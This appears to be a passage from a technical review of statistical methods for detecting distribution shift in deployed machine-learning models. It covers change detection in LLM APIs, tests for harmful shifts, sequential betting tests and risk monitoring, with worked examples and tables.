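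An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed since an earlier date doesn't need the weights. Some services return log probabilities with their answers, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares these across dates. By its estimate, a year of monitoring costs $0.14, compared with $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests for changes in services that return only text. Both papers use two-sample tests between dates, so a service that ran the wrong model from the start would pass.

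| Test | Data from the service, per test | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 responses | 250 responses from the weights, plus calibration |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 responses | 10,000 responses from the weights |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 responses | The weights, plus calibration for each configuration |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 20 tokens with log probabilities | Earlier outputs of the same service |

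For closed models such as GPT-5, the auditor has no access to the weights and must use responses from the official service as a reference sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers this way, and one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller always serves the official model, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent. A reseller could pass on those prompts and still use a cheaper model for others.

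## Deciding whether a detected difference is harmful

After detecting a shift, a team has to decide whether to act on it, because retraining a model or taking it out of use is expensive and many shifts do no damage. A shift is harmful if it reduces the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance, such as five percentage points of accuracy. The p-value from a two-sample test does not measure this reduction.

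### Significant but harmless

The rotated 6s in MNIST are one example of a highly significant difference that did the classifier no noticeable harm. Rabanser and colleagues found another in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from different angles. They used views from 0° to 175° as the reference data and views from 180° to 355° as the deployment data. Their tests detected the change of viewpoint, but the change did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

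With enough data, a test will reject for almost any difference, however trivial. Suppose the share of class A rises from 20% to 20.5%, and the model is right on 95% of class A inputs and 90% of other inputs. The change raises accuracy by 0.025 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, a test detects the change in class share about 80% of the time, and with a million it almost always does.

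The tolerated drop in accuracy has to depend on how much harm errors cause, not on the sample size. Nguyen and colleagues classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the smallest drop they could distinguish from noise with 1,280 inputs. By the same formula, 128,000 inputs would lower the threshold to 0.48 points. This is a sensible way to check that a drop is real, but a hospital might consider a real drop of half a point acceptable and a drop of four points dangerous.

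### Why the direction of a shift matters

Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift, the rule for the labels stays the same, so e(x) does too. The change in the overall error rate is then

error under q − error under p = sum over x of [q(x) − p(x)] e(x)

A two-sample test responds to the size of the differences q(x) − p(x), but harm also depends on where they occur. If q puts more weight than p does on inputs that the model handles well, the error rate falls.

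The tumour-detection model described earlier would lose ten points of accuracy if it were used only at its worst hospital, and gain 6.6 points if it were used only at its best. If each hospital supplied a fifth of the training images, the L1 distance from the training mix of hospitals would be 1.6 in both cases. A test of equality should reject in both.

Since e(x) lies between 0 and 1, the formula also implies that the error rate can't rise by more than half the L1 distance between p(x) and q(x). Under covariate shift, an L1 distance of 0.02 can therefore lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. This limit does not apply if the rule for the labels also changes.

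A model can also be unreliable on some inputs when there is no shift. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how much of the deployment distribution the training data cover poorly. It divides inputs into states, such as an activity combined with a sensor position, and adds up the probabilities of all states with fewer than τ training examples. For τ = 1, this is the probability that an input's state never occurred in training. A standard estimate is the number of states seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 30 of 1,000 observations are the only ones in their state, about 3% of future inputs will be in new states.

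Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers defined the states. Most diagnosis codes will have few examples when a few hundred admissions are spread over many codes, and a model can often generalise from one code to a similar one. The measure is more useful for deciding where to collect data than for predicting accuracy.

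### Testing whether a batch is worse

Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, replaces the null hypothesis of equality with a one-sided one: the batch is not substantively worse than the reference sample. The method, called D-SOS, works as follows:

1. Choose an outlier score for which higher values are worse, such as the model's uncertainty or its prediction error.
2. Score every observation in both samples.
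3. At each possible threshold, compare the shares of the two samples that score above it.
4. Combine these comparisons into one number, with more weight on high thresholds, and reject if the number is unusually large.

Without weights, this number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a random batch observation scores higher than a random reference observation, so it is 0.5 when there is no shift. To see what the weights add, let v be the share of the reference sample below a threshold and B(v) the share of the batch above it. Then

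weighted area = integral from 0 to 1 of w(v) B(v) dv

A constant weight of 1 gives the ordinary AUC. A simple weight that favours high thresholds is w(v) = 3v²:

| Batch | AUC | Weighted area |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the reference | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Every score at the reference median | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Half the scores below all reference scores, half above | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AUC is the same in all three cases. The weighted area falls for the second batch, which is more ordinary than usual, and rises for the third, half of which is extreme. A one-sided test therefore rejects only the third batch, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores would also reject the second.

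The result depends on the choice of score. Kamulete illustrates this with a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, described by four measurements. The task is to predict the species. Two-thirds of the flowers served for training and one-third for testing, and Kamulete compared four scores:

- the probability, according to a classifier, that the flower is from the test set
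- how isolated the flower is from the others
- the prediction error of a random forest
- the uncertainty of the random forest's prediction

In one version, the test set was a random third of the flowers. The first score, which amounts to a test of equality, gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other three gave no strong evidence of a problem. Because a random split doesn't change the underlying distribution, the low p-value is better described as a false alarm than as a harmless shift, which is how Kamulete presents it.

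In the other, more informative version, the test set consisted of the flowers in the densest part of the data. As expected, the isolation score did not indicate a problem. But the prediction error and the uncertainty both indicated that the test set was worse, because two of the species, versicolor and virginica, overlap in that region. A score based on density would have led a team to consider these flowers safe when they were the hardest to classify. A score based on error or uncertainty is therefore a better choice if the concern is accuracy.

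Prediction error requires labels, while uncertainty does not. But a model can be confidently wrong, so a test based on uncertainty can miss harm.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Kamulete compares D-SOS to a non-inferiority trial, which checks that a new treatment is not appreciably worse than an old one. Both are one-sided, but their null hypotheses are opposite. In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least a stated margin, and the researchers need enough data to reject it. In D-SOS, the null hypothesis is that the batch is acceptable, so a batch of five observations will usually pass because it provides so little evidence.

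D-SOS also has no explicit margin. If a team calibrates it by permutation, the threshold is computed assuming q = p, so with a very large batch the test can reject because of a tiny rise in the scores.

With labels, a team can run a true non-inferiority test. Suppose the model's error rate was 10% and the team can tolerate anything below 15%. The null hypothesis is that the error rate is now 15% or more. If it is still 10%, about 280 randomly chosen, labelled inputs give the test an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. A rejection is evidence that the error rate is still below 15%.

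### The price of tolerating small differences

A team without labels could instead use a test that tolerates small differences between the input distributions. Such a tolerant test must accept if the L1 distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂. The ordinary test of equality is the special case ε₁ = 0.

A test that tolerates small differences can require many more observations than a test of exact equality. For k categories, testing equality with a known reference takes on the order of √k observations. Bhattacharya and Valiant point out that distinguishing a distance below 0.1 from one above 0.9 takes on the order of k/log k, even if the reference is known to be uniform. With a million categories, ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 observations instead of 1,000.

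In the earlier example of the repeat-counting test, with a batch of 5,000 and a million equally likely categories, the expected number of matches doubled when half the categories disappeared, an L1 distance of 1. It also doubles if one category's probability rises by a tenth of a percentage point, an L1 distance of only about 0.002. A test of equality can reject in both cases, but a tolerant test has to accept the small shift and reject the large one, so counting matches alone is not enough.

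Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost between these extremes. With a known reference, the required batch size is on the order of

√k / ε₂² + (k / log k) × the larger of ρ and ρ², where ρ = ε₁ / ε₂²

This is a lower bound. Their own test needs at most the same expression without the division by log k. For a million categories and ε₂ = 0.5, ignoring constants, the bounds are:

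| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,300 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,900 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 404,000 |

Tolerating a distance of about 1/√k, here 0.001, requires almost no additional samples. With larger tolerances, the additional samples soon make up most of the total. When both distributions are unknown, tolerance adds the same number of samples, but the two-sample test itself requires more.

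Testing with a tolerance needs far fewer samples on a short representation. With ten predicted classes, k/log k is tiny, and a team can check whether any class share has moved by more than two percentage points. However, half the L1 distance limits the rise in the error rate only when the distance is measured on the full inputs. Two batches can have the same shares of predicted classes and very different error rates, as with the fainter strain of pneumonia.

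### Labelling the most unusual inputs

Since harm depends on the model, another approach is to check how the model behaves on the inputs that changed. Rabanser and colleagues take the inputs that their domain classifier most confidently assigns to the batch and have someone label them. If the deployed model is much less accurate on these inputs than on the reference sample, they treat the shift as harmful.

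The method assumes that someone can supply correct labels, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It has no formal guarantee, but in their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to approximate the model's accuracy well, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. The method correctly classed the rotated 6s as harmless.

Inputs selected for being unusual don't represent the whole batch, so the model's accuracy on them can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. If a tenth of the batch is strange and the model fails on all of it, accuracy on the most unusual inputs could be zero while overall accuracy is still above 80%. Labeling the unusual inputs is more useful for finding out what the model gets wrong. A random sample is better for measuring how much those errors matter, and 100 random labels would estimate overall accuracy with a standard error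 of about three percentage points.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test that doesn't require labels for the batch. Training data constrain a model's predictions more tightly on some inputs than on others. If a second model can match the first on the training data but disagree with it on the batch, the training data don't determine the right predictions there, and the team has little reason to trust either model on those inputs.

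Their test, Detectron, has four steps:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model to reproduce the correct labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with the deployed model.
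4. Repeat the process on 100 held-out reference batches of the same size, and reject if the real batch produced more disagreement than 95% of them.

Agreement on the training data has to take priority over disagreement on the batch. For a batch of 50, each disagreement therefore counts 1/51 as much as one correctly classified training example, so disagreeing on the entire batch counts less than getting one more training example right. A variant of the test replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, which is high when the classifiers disagree with one another.

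Ginsberg and colleagues compared tests on three shifts that had substantially reduced accuracy: a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue images from other hospitals, and heart-disease records from other health systems. The table gives the percentage of 100 batches in which each test detected the shift, first for batches of 10 observations and then for batches of 50.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | Tissue | Heart disease |
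|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35, 92 | 97, 100 | 45, 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33, 68 | 14, 82 | 13, 64 |
| Per-feature, on class probabilities | 7, 12 | 16, 87 | 13, 46 |
| Classifier test | 3, 4 | 11, 59 | 15, 98 |
| Deep kernel | 24, 5 | 42, 69 | 9, 27 |

Detectron's results for small batches are impressive, but all three shifts tested were harmful. The experiments measured false alarms only on batches with no shift, so they don't show how often Detectron flags a harmless shift. The paper's theorem also doesn't address harm. It proves that, for classifiers scored on new data, a large enough excess of disagreement implies covariate shift, but it doesn't prove that the shift causes errors.

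The method also depends on the type of model. If the model is too simple, the new classifiers may be unable to disagree with the deployed model even where it is wrong. If they are trained for too long, they learn to disagree on every input, with or without a shift. Because the test assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged, it can't detect concept shift.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) extends the idea with D3M, a monitor that needs no training data after deployment. Under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M provably detects a drop in performance and resists false alarms from harmless changes.

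### A guarantee for batches that pass

None of these tests guarantees that a model will be accurate on a batch that passes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a procedure that does. It receives labelled training data and an unlabelled batch, and either rejects the batch or returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

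- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate under q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if q(x) = p(x), it accepts.

The procedure assumes that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the correct labels follow a simple rule, such as a halfspace, where a flat boundary separates the two classes. It makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs under q.

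Suppose that the training inputs have two features with a standard normal distribution, and that the true boundary is a straight line through the centre. The learner estimates the line's angle from the training data to within one degree, so it can be wrong only on points within one degree of the estimated line. These points form two narrow wedges, which contain 4/360, or 1.1%, of the training distribution. The learner measures the share of the batch that falls in the wedges. If the share is 1%, the error rate is at most about 1%, however much the rest of the batch has changed. If the share is 30%, the learner rejects the batch because the error rate could be that high.

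Unlike an equality test, this check accepts a batch that has moved to a safe region. However, for boundaries that need not pass through the centre, the method can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

A more general method compares the moments of the batch, such as means, variances and correlations, with those of the training distribution. If they match up to a high enough order, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If a polynomial is close to the correct rule in training and the moments match, it stays close on the batch. Klivans and colleagues use this method for decision trees and combinations of halfspaces.

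When no classifier of the chosen type fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens to an error rate of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of errors under p and q that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. A team can't estimate λ without labels from q. For example, if the inputs are the same but every label has flipped, λ is 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

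The results are theorems about simple classifiers, so they don't apply to large neural networks. Completeness is also a weak requirement, because it lets a procedure reject any batch that differs from p at all. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses this by requiring procedures to accept small shifts, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a newer version. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives the first procedures of this kind that must accept a wide class of harmless shifts, including some to distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates rejecting a whole batch to abstaining on individual inputs.

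### Estimating performance without labels

A team can also try to estimate the model's current performance directly. Importance weighting gives each labelled reference example the weight q(x)/p(x), so that the weighted reference inputs resemble the batch, and then measures performance on the weighted examples. It assumes that the relationship between recorded inputs and labels has not changed.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using the example of a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity falls in two situations. In one, users listen less and are more likely to cancel. In the other, a database error replaces many users' activity with zero, although their behaviour hasn't changed. The recorded inputs may look similar in both situations, but the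 correct predictions differ.

The researchers compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new input to a labelled reference example and assumes that the shift did not change the labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
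|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but otherwise its estimate is worse than assuming that performance has not changed. Leest and colleagues therefore use pipeline records, such as whether a database lookup failed, to reproduce both kinds of change on labelled reference data. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it requires records that many teams may not keep.

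### Evidence from chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A kernel test that combined an autoencoder with the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay. But the classifier's average AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without, stayed roughly stable during the first wave.

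A small change in average scores does not show that the shift was harmless, because an average can hide larger changes for individual conditions. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some conditions changed more. An average over a fixed list of conditions also can't reveal errors on a new disease outside that list.

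The test's sensitivity was largely unrelated to clinical importance. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference. For an increase in male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, and with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

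*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier reduces an image to a representation of 1,024 numbers and computes its outputs from weighted sums of them. The researchers altered these numbers only in directions that cancel out in the sums, so the predictions stayed the same. A kernel test on the representation flagged all six alterations, although none could have caused an error, while the same test on the outputs flagged none.

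The researchers then applied 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blur, noise and rotation. The representation test raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and the output test for 52%. The researchers measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, and checked which signals predicted it. The best predictor was how far the average predicted probabilities had moved. The signals from the representation did no better than guessing the average harm every time.

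But the ranking depended on the definition of harm, and a signal from the representation was the best predictor of losses in AUC and F1. Both classifiers also performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and the changes were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The experiment with the cancelled alterations is more general, because any model whose output doesn't depend on some directions in its representation can produce the same kind of false alarm.

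### The case for testing equality

Equality tests still have advantages despite these results. They don't require a definition of harm, which helps when performance measures conflict. They also don't require labels, so Kore and colleagues recommend them when a diagnosis takes weeks to confirm or continuous labelling is too expensive. The team can then use alarms to decide when to pay for labels.

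Even a harmless shift can be worth knowing about because, as Arnal and colleagues note, it can be a symptom of wrong assumptions or changed conditions. The database error above might reduce accuracy only slightly today, but much more once the mix of users changes. Guan and Zhou treat a shift in the inputs as a sign that something has changed, but not as a reliable predictor of worse performance.

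Equality tests can also show when the labelled evaluation sample needs updating, as Kore and colleagues point out. If a hospital checks its model on a fixed mix of patients and the real mix changes, the measured accuracy no longer describes the patients the hospital treats.

A rejected equality test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough on its own to withdraw a model. The team should first check for pipeline errors, which may be quick to fix, and then label a random sample large enough for its tolerance. The 280 labels in the earlier example cover only the overall error rate. To do the same for each of five patient groups, the team would need about 280 labels per group, or 1,400 in total. If labels arrive gradually, the team can instead track the error rate over time, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) and *Prediction-Powered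 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) propose.

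## Testing repeatedly during deployment

A team that runs a valid 5% test daily on independent batches should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and has a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. It therefore has to control errors over the whole monitoring period, not only for each batch.

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction across the year. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 365 tests below 5%, the team tests each batch at a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift each day at the 0.05 level, that chance falls to 16% at the stricter level. The average wait for an alarm rises from just over one day to more than six. A permutation test would also need at least 7,299 shuffles to produce such a small p-value.

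With this correction, the team still judges each batch alone, although six mildly suspicious batches in a row may be strong evidence together. The team could pool all the data since launch and repeat an ordinary test as the pool grows, but then false alarms accumulate again. A 5% test run five times, once after each fifth of the data, gives at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a nominal 10% test, checking the result repeatedly as up to 1,000 observations arrived. The false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

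### One reference sample, many batches

The figure of 18 false alarms a year assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not when they share a reference sample. If the average confidence in the reference sample happens to be too high, every normal batch will look slightly low by comparison. For a two-sample test of averages, the z-values of any two normal batches have a correlation of m/(n + m). The table shows how much the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test depends on the reference sample.

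| Reference size | Correlation | False alarms if the reference average is exactly right | False alarms if it is off by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = m | 0.50 | 0.6% | 22% |
| n = 5m | 0.17 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| n = 100m | 0.01 | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Because these tests allow for sampling error in the reference, their false alarm rate averages 5% across reference samples. The team uses only one sample, so its own rate depends on how accurate that sample is. With n = 5m, an accurate reference sample leads to about 12 false alarms a year, and one that is off by two standard errors leads to 39. About one in 22 reference samples is at least that far off.

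Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the same problem for single inputs. A conformal p-value ranks a new input's score among the n reference scores. If low scores are unusual, it is

(1 + number of reference scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

Any two p-values computed from the same reference sample of size n have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This correlation is tiny, but its effect accumulates when a test combines many p-values. Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms, assumes they are independent. With three times as many new inputs as reference inputs, its false alarm rate at a nominal 5% level is 20.5% overall, and at least 71.7% for the worst tenth of reference samples.

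A team can also flag each input whose p-value is at most 0.1. The false alarm rate then varies between reference samples, following a beta distribution with an average of about 10%. With 100 reference inputs, the rate exceeds 15% for about one reference sample in 18. Stricter thresholds need more reference data. At a threshold of 0.01, there is still a 3% chance that the rate exceeds 1.5%, even with 1,600 reference inputs.

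Bates and colleagues therefore raise the p-values until they are valid for at least a chosen share of reference samples, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference inputs, this turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjusted p-values are independent once the reference sample is fixed, so standard methods can combine them.

No useful test can extend this guarantee to every reference sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves that a test with such a guarantee for every distribution would have power no higher than its false alarm rate.

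### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets a team check the evidence after every observation and stop at any time. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the usual construction as a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each bet before seeing the next observation:

new wealth = old wealth × b(x)

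The payoff b(x) is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. When the average is exactly 1, the wealth is a test martingale. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level.

Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For example, take α = 0.05 and suppose the gambler starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20. Choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable on average, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. This argument doesn't depend on how long the gambler plays, so the bound holds whether testing lasts a week or ten years.

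For example, suppose half of all inputs under p have a confidence below 0.9. The gambler suspects that confidence has fallen and always stakes half of the current wealth on "below". A correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results when the median of 0.9 is estimated from only 19 reference inputs.

| Observation | Confidence | Wealth, median exact | Wealth, 19 reference inputs |
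|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Below | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | Above | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Below | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Below | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 | Below | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | Below | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| 11 | Below | 28.8 | 9.2 |

Observations 5, 7 and 9 are also below 0.9. With an exact median, the test raises an alarm at observation 11, when the wealth of 28.8 corresponds to a p-value of 1/28.8 = 0.035. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 11 observations would give a p-value of 0.006. The sequential test gives weaker evidence because it allows stopping at any time.

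The last column uses a formula from Kuang and Xia. The n reference values divide the line into n + 1 slots, and under the null hypothesis the probability that observation t falls in slot j is

(1 + number of earlier observations in slot j) / (n + t)

With 19 reference inputs, ten of the 20 slots lie below the median, so the fair probability of "below" is 10/20 for the first observation and 11/21 for the second. This probability rises because a run of low values may only mean that the reference median is too high. The gambler assigns "below" a probability of 0.75, so each observation below the median multiplies the gambler's money by 0.75 divided by the fair probability. If every later observation is also below 0.9, the alarm comes at observation 19. With 999 reference inputs it would come at observation 11, as with an exact median.

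As with batch tests, a small reference sample limits power no matter how much deployment data the team collects. Suppose the data are normal and the mean shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 reference observations, no 5% test that is valid for all distributions can detect this shift more than 64% of the time, even if it runs forever.

Kuang and Xia tested their method on corrupted photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 50 reference images, it reached an 80% detection rate after 20 corrupted images, while an earlier method by Shaer and colleagues needed 94. With 20 reference images, it needed 28 corrupted images, and the earlier method did not reach 80% within 5,000. The basic version tests whether scores are mostly higher or mostly lower than the reference scores, so it almost never detected changes in spread alone. A second version detects such changes, and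 a team can run both by splitting the initial wealth between them.

### Shifts that arrive late

The gambler loses money while there is no shift. In the example with an exact median, 100 normal observations would typically reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.0000006, and the gambler would have to win back the loss after a shift. The method of Shaer and colleagues reduces its bets when there is little evidence, but Liu and colleagues found that its median detection delay still grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

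They instead divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing, and the total wealth still gives a valid test. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier ones. Its delay grows logarithmically with the length of the normal period, and they prove that no test with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid this growth.

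The guarantee holds for the reference sample the team has drawn, unless that sample is among a small share δ of unlucky ones. If α and δ are both 5%, the overall probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

Older methods of change detection, such as CUSUM, usually control the average run length, the average time until a false alarm. One way to do this is to start a new sequential test at level δ with every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. The average run length is then at least 1/δ, but a false alarm will eventually occur. This is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a quick check. If an alarm would take the model out of use, it is better to limit the probability of any false alarm over the model's lifetime.

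Sequential tests can also use a classifier. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) describes such a test for two streams observed side by side, such as data from two hospitals. The test remains valid when both streams drift in the same way, whereas ordinary permutation tests can exceed their intended false alarm rate.

### Monitoring the error rate

If labels arrive, even late, a team can monitor the model's errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis

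running risk ≤ reference risk + tolerance, at all times

Risk is the expected loss, such as the error rate, and the running risk is its average over all deployment data so far. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the reference risk once, then updates a lower confidence bound on the running risk as labels arrive. This lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. For example, with a measured reference error of 10%, an upper bound of 12.5% and a tolerance of five percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 17.5% to raise an alarm.

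The deployment data must be independent but may keep changing in distribution. In an experiment with distorted handwritten digits and a tolerance of ten points, the only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which was arguably the mildest distortion to a person.

The running average responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then doubles to 20%, the running error rate takes another year to reach 15%, assuming a constant flow of inputs. A team that needs a faster response can restart the test periodically, with a correction for the number of restarts, or use a method designed to detect changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies such a method to harmful shifts, and the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

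*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the delay when labels are scarce. A second model, or the deployed model itself, predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs. A small labelled sample then corrects the resulting estimate:

estimated risk = risk on predicted labels + average of (true loss − loss on predicted label)

The correction uses only labelled inputs. If the predicted labels imply an error rate of 12%, but on the labelled inputs they understate the true error rate by three points, the corrected estimate is 15%. This estimate is unbiased even if the predicted labels are poor, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample.

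The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step. In an image task, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. The method shortened the delay by about 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. The experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, so a team that tolerates fewer false alarms would wait longer.

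### Window size and delay

A team using batch tests must choose how many observations to put in each batch. Smaller batches allow earlier decisions but give each test less power. A fair comparison of batch sizes holds the false alarm rate per observation constant. The table compares sizes for a test of an average with a very large reference sample, allowing one false alarm per 1,280 observations. It gives the average number of observations from the start of a shift to the alarm, if the shift begins with a new batch.

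| Shift in the average | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 17 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 44 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 238 | 157 | 124 |

The best batch size depends on the shift, which the team doesn't know in advance. The team can run tests with several batch sizes and correct for multiple testing, or use a sequential test.

Almansour and Tonguz compared monitoring tools for drones on batches of three sizes. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% when they applied it to aerial photographs from a different dataset. Larger batches generally improved detection, but the methods differed greatly. A Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, detected the shift at high rates even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches.

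They measured only how long the test takes to run, because the time needed to collect a batch depends on the application. At one image a minute, a batch of 64 takes more than an hour to collect, so a faster test would hardly help, but at 30 images a second the same batch takes about two seconds, and the test's running time can matter.

Single-image detectors don't have to wait for a batch of images. The six tested took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but separated the two datasets only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

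### Static and updated references

A static reference sample leads to alarms about expected changes, such as the arrival of winter. Replacing it with recent data prevents these alarms but can hide slow drift.

Suppose an average drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and a team compares each day's batch of 100 inputs with the 700 inputs from the previous week. The expected gap is only 0.04 standard deviations, so a 5% test rejects on 6.6% of days, although the average moves by 3.65 standard deviations in a year. Comparing each batch with a fixed sample of 700 inputs from the first week would reveal the drift clearly within two months.

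Conformal martingales often rank each input among all the inputs seen so far. After a shift, the new inputs join this reference set and gradually come to look normal. If the shift is present from the first day, the stream contains no change to detect. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such martingales did not grow in this case, even though the shift was harmful.

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (Wang, 2026) compares static and updated references on real data from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The data come in blocks of about a minute, grouped into longer runs. Wang added eight kinds of artificial fault and calibrated each method on earlier runs, aiming for false alarms on 1% of normal blocks. The detection rates below use thresholds adjusted afterwards to give exactly 1%.

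| Reference | Actual false alarm rate | Faulty blocks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Static, from earlier runs | 9.1% | 7% |
| Moving average | 1.3% | 17% |
| Other blocks in the same run | 0.9% | 25% |
| Same run, with a trained classifier | 1.0% | 43% |

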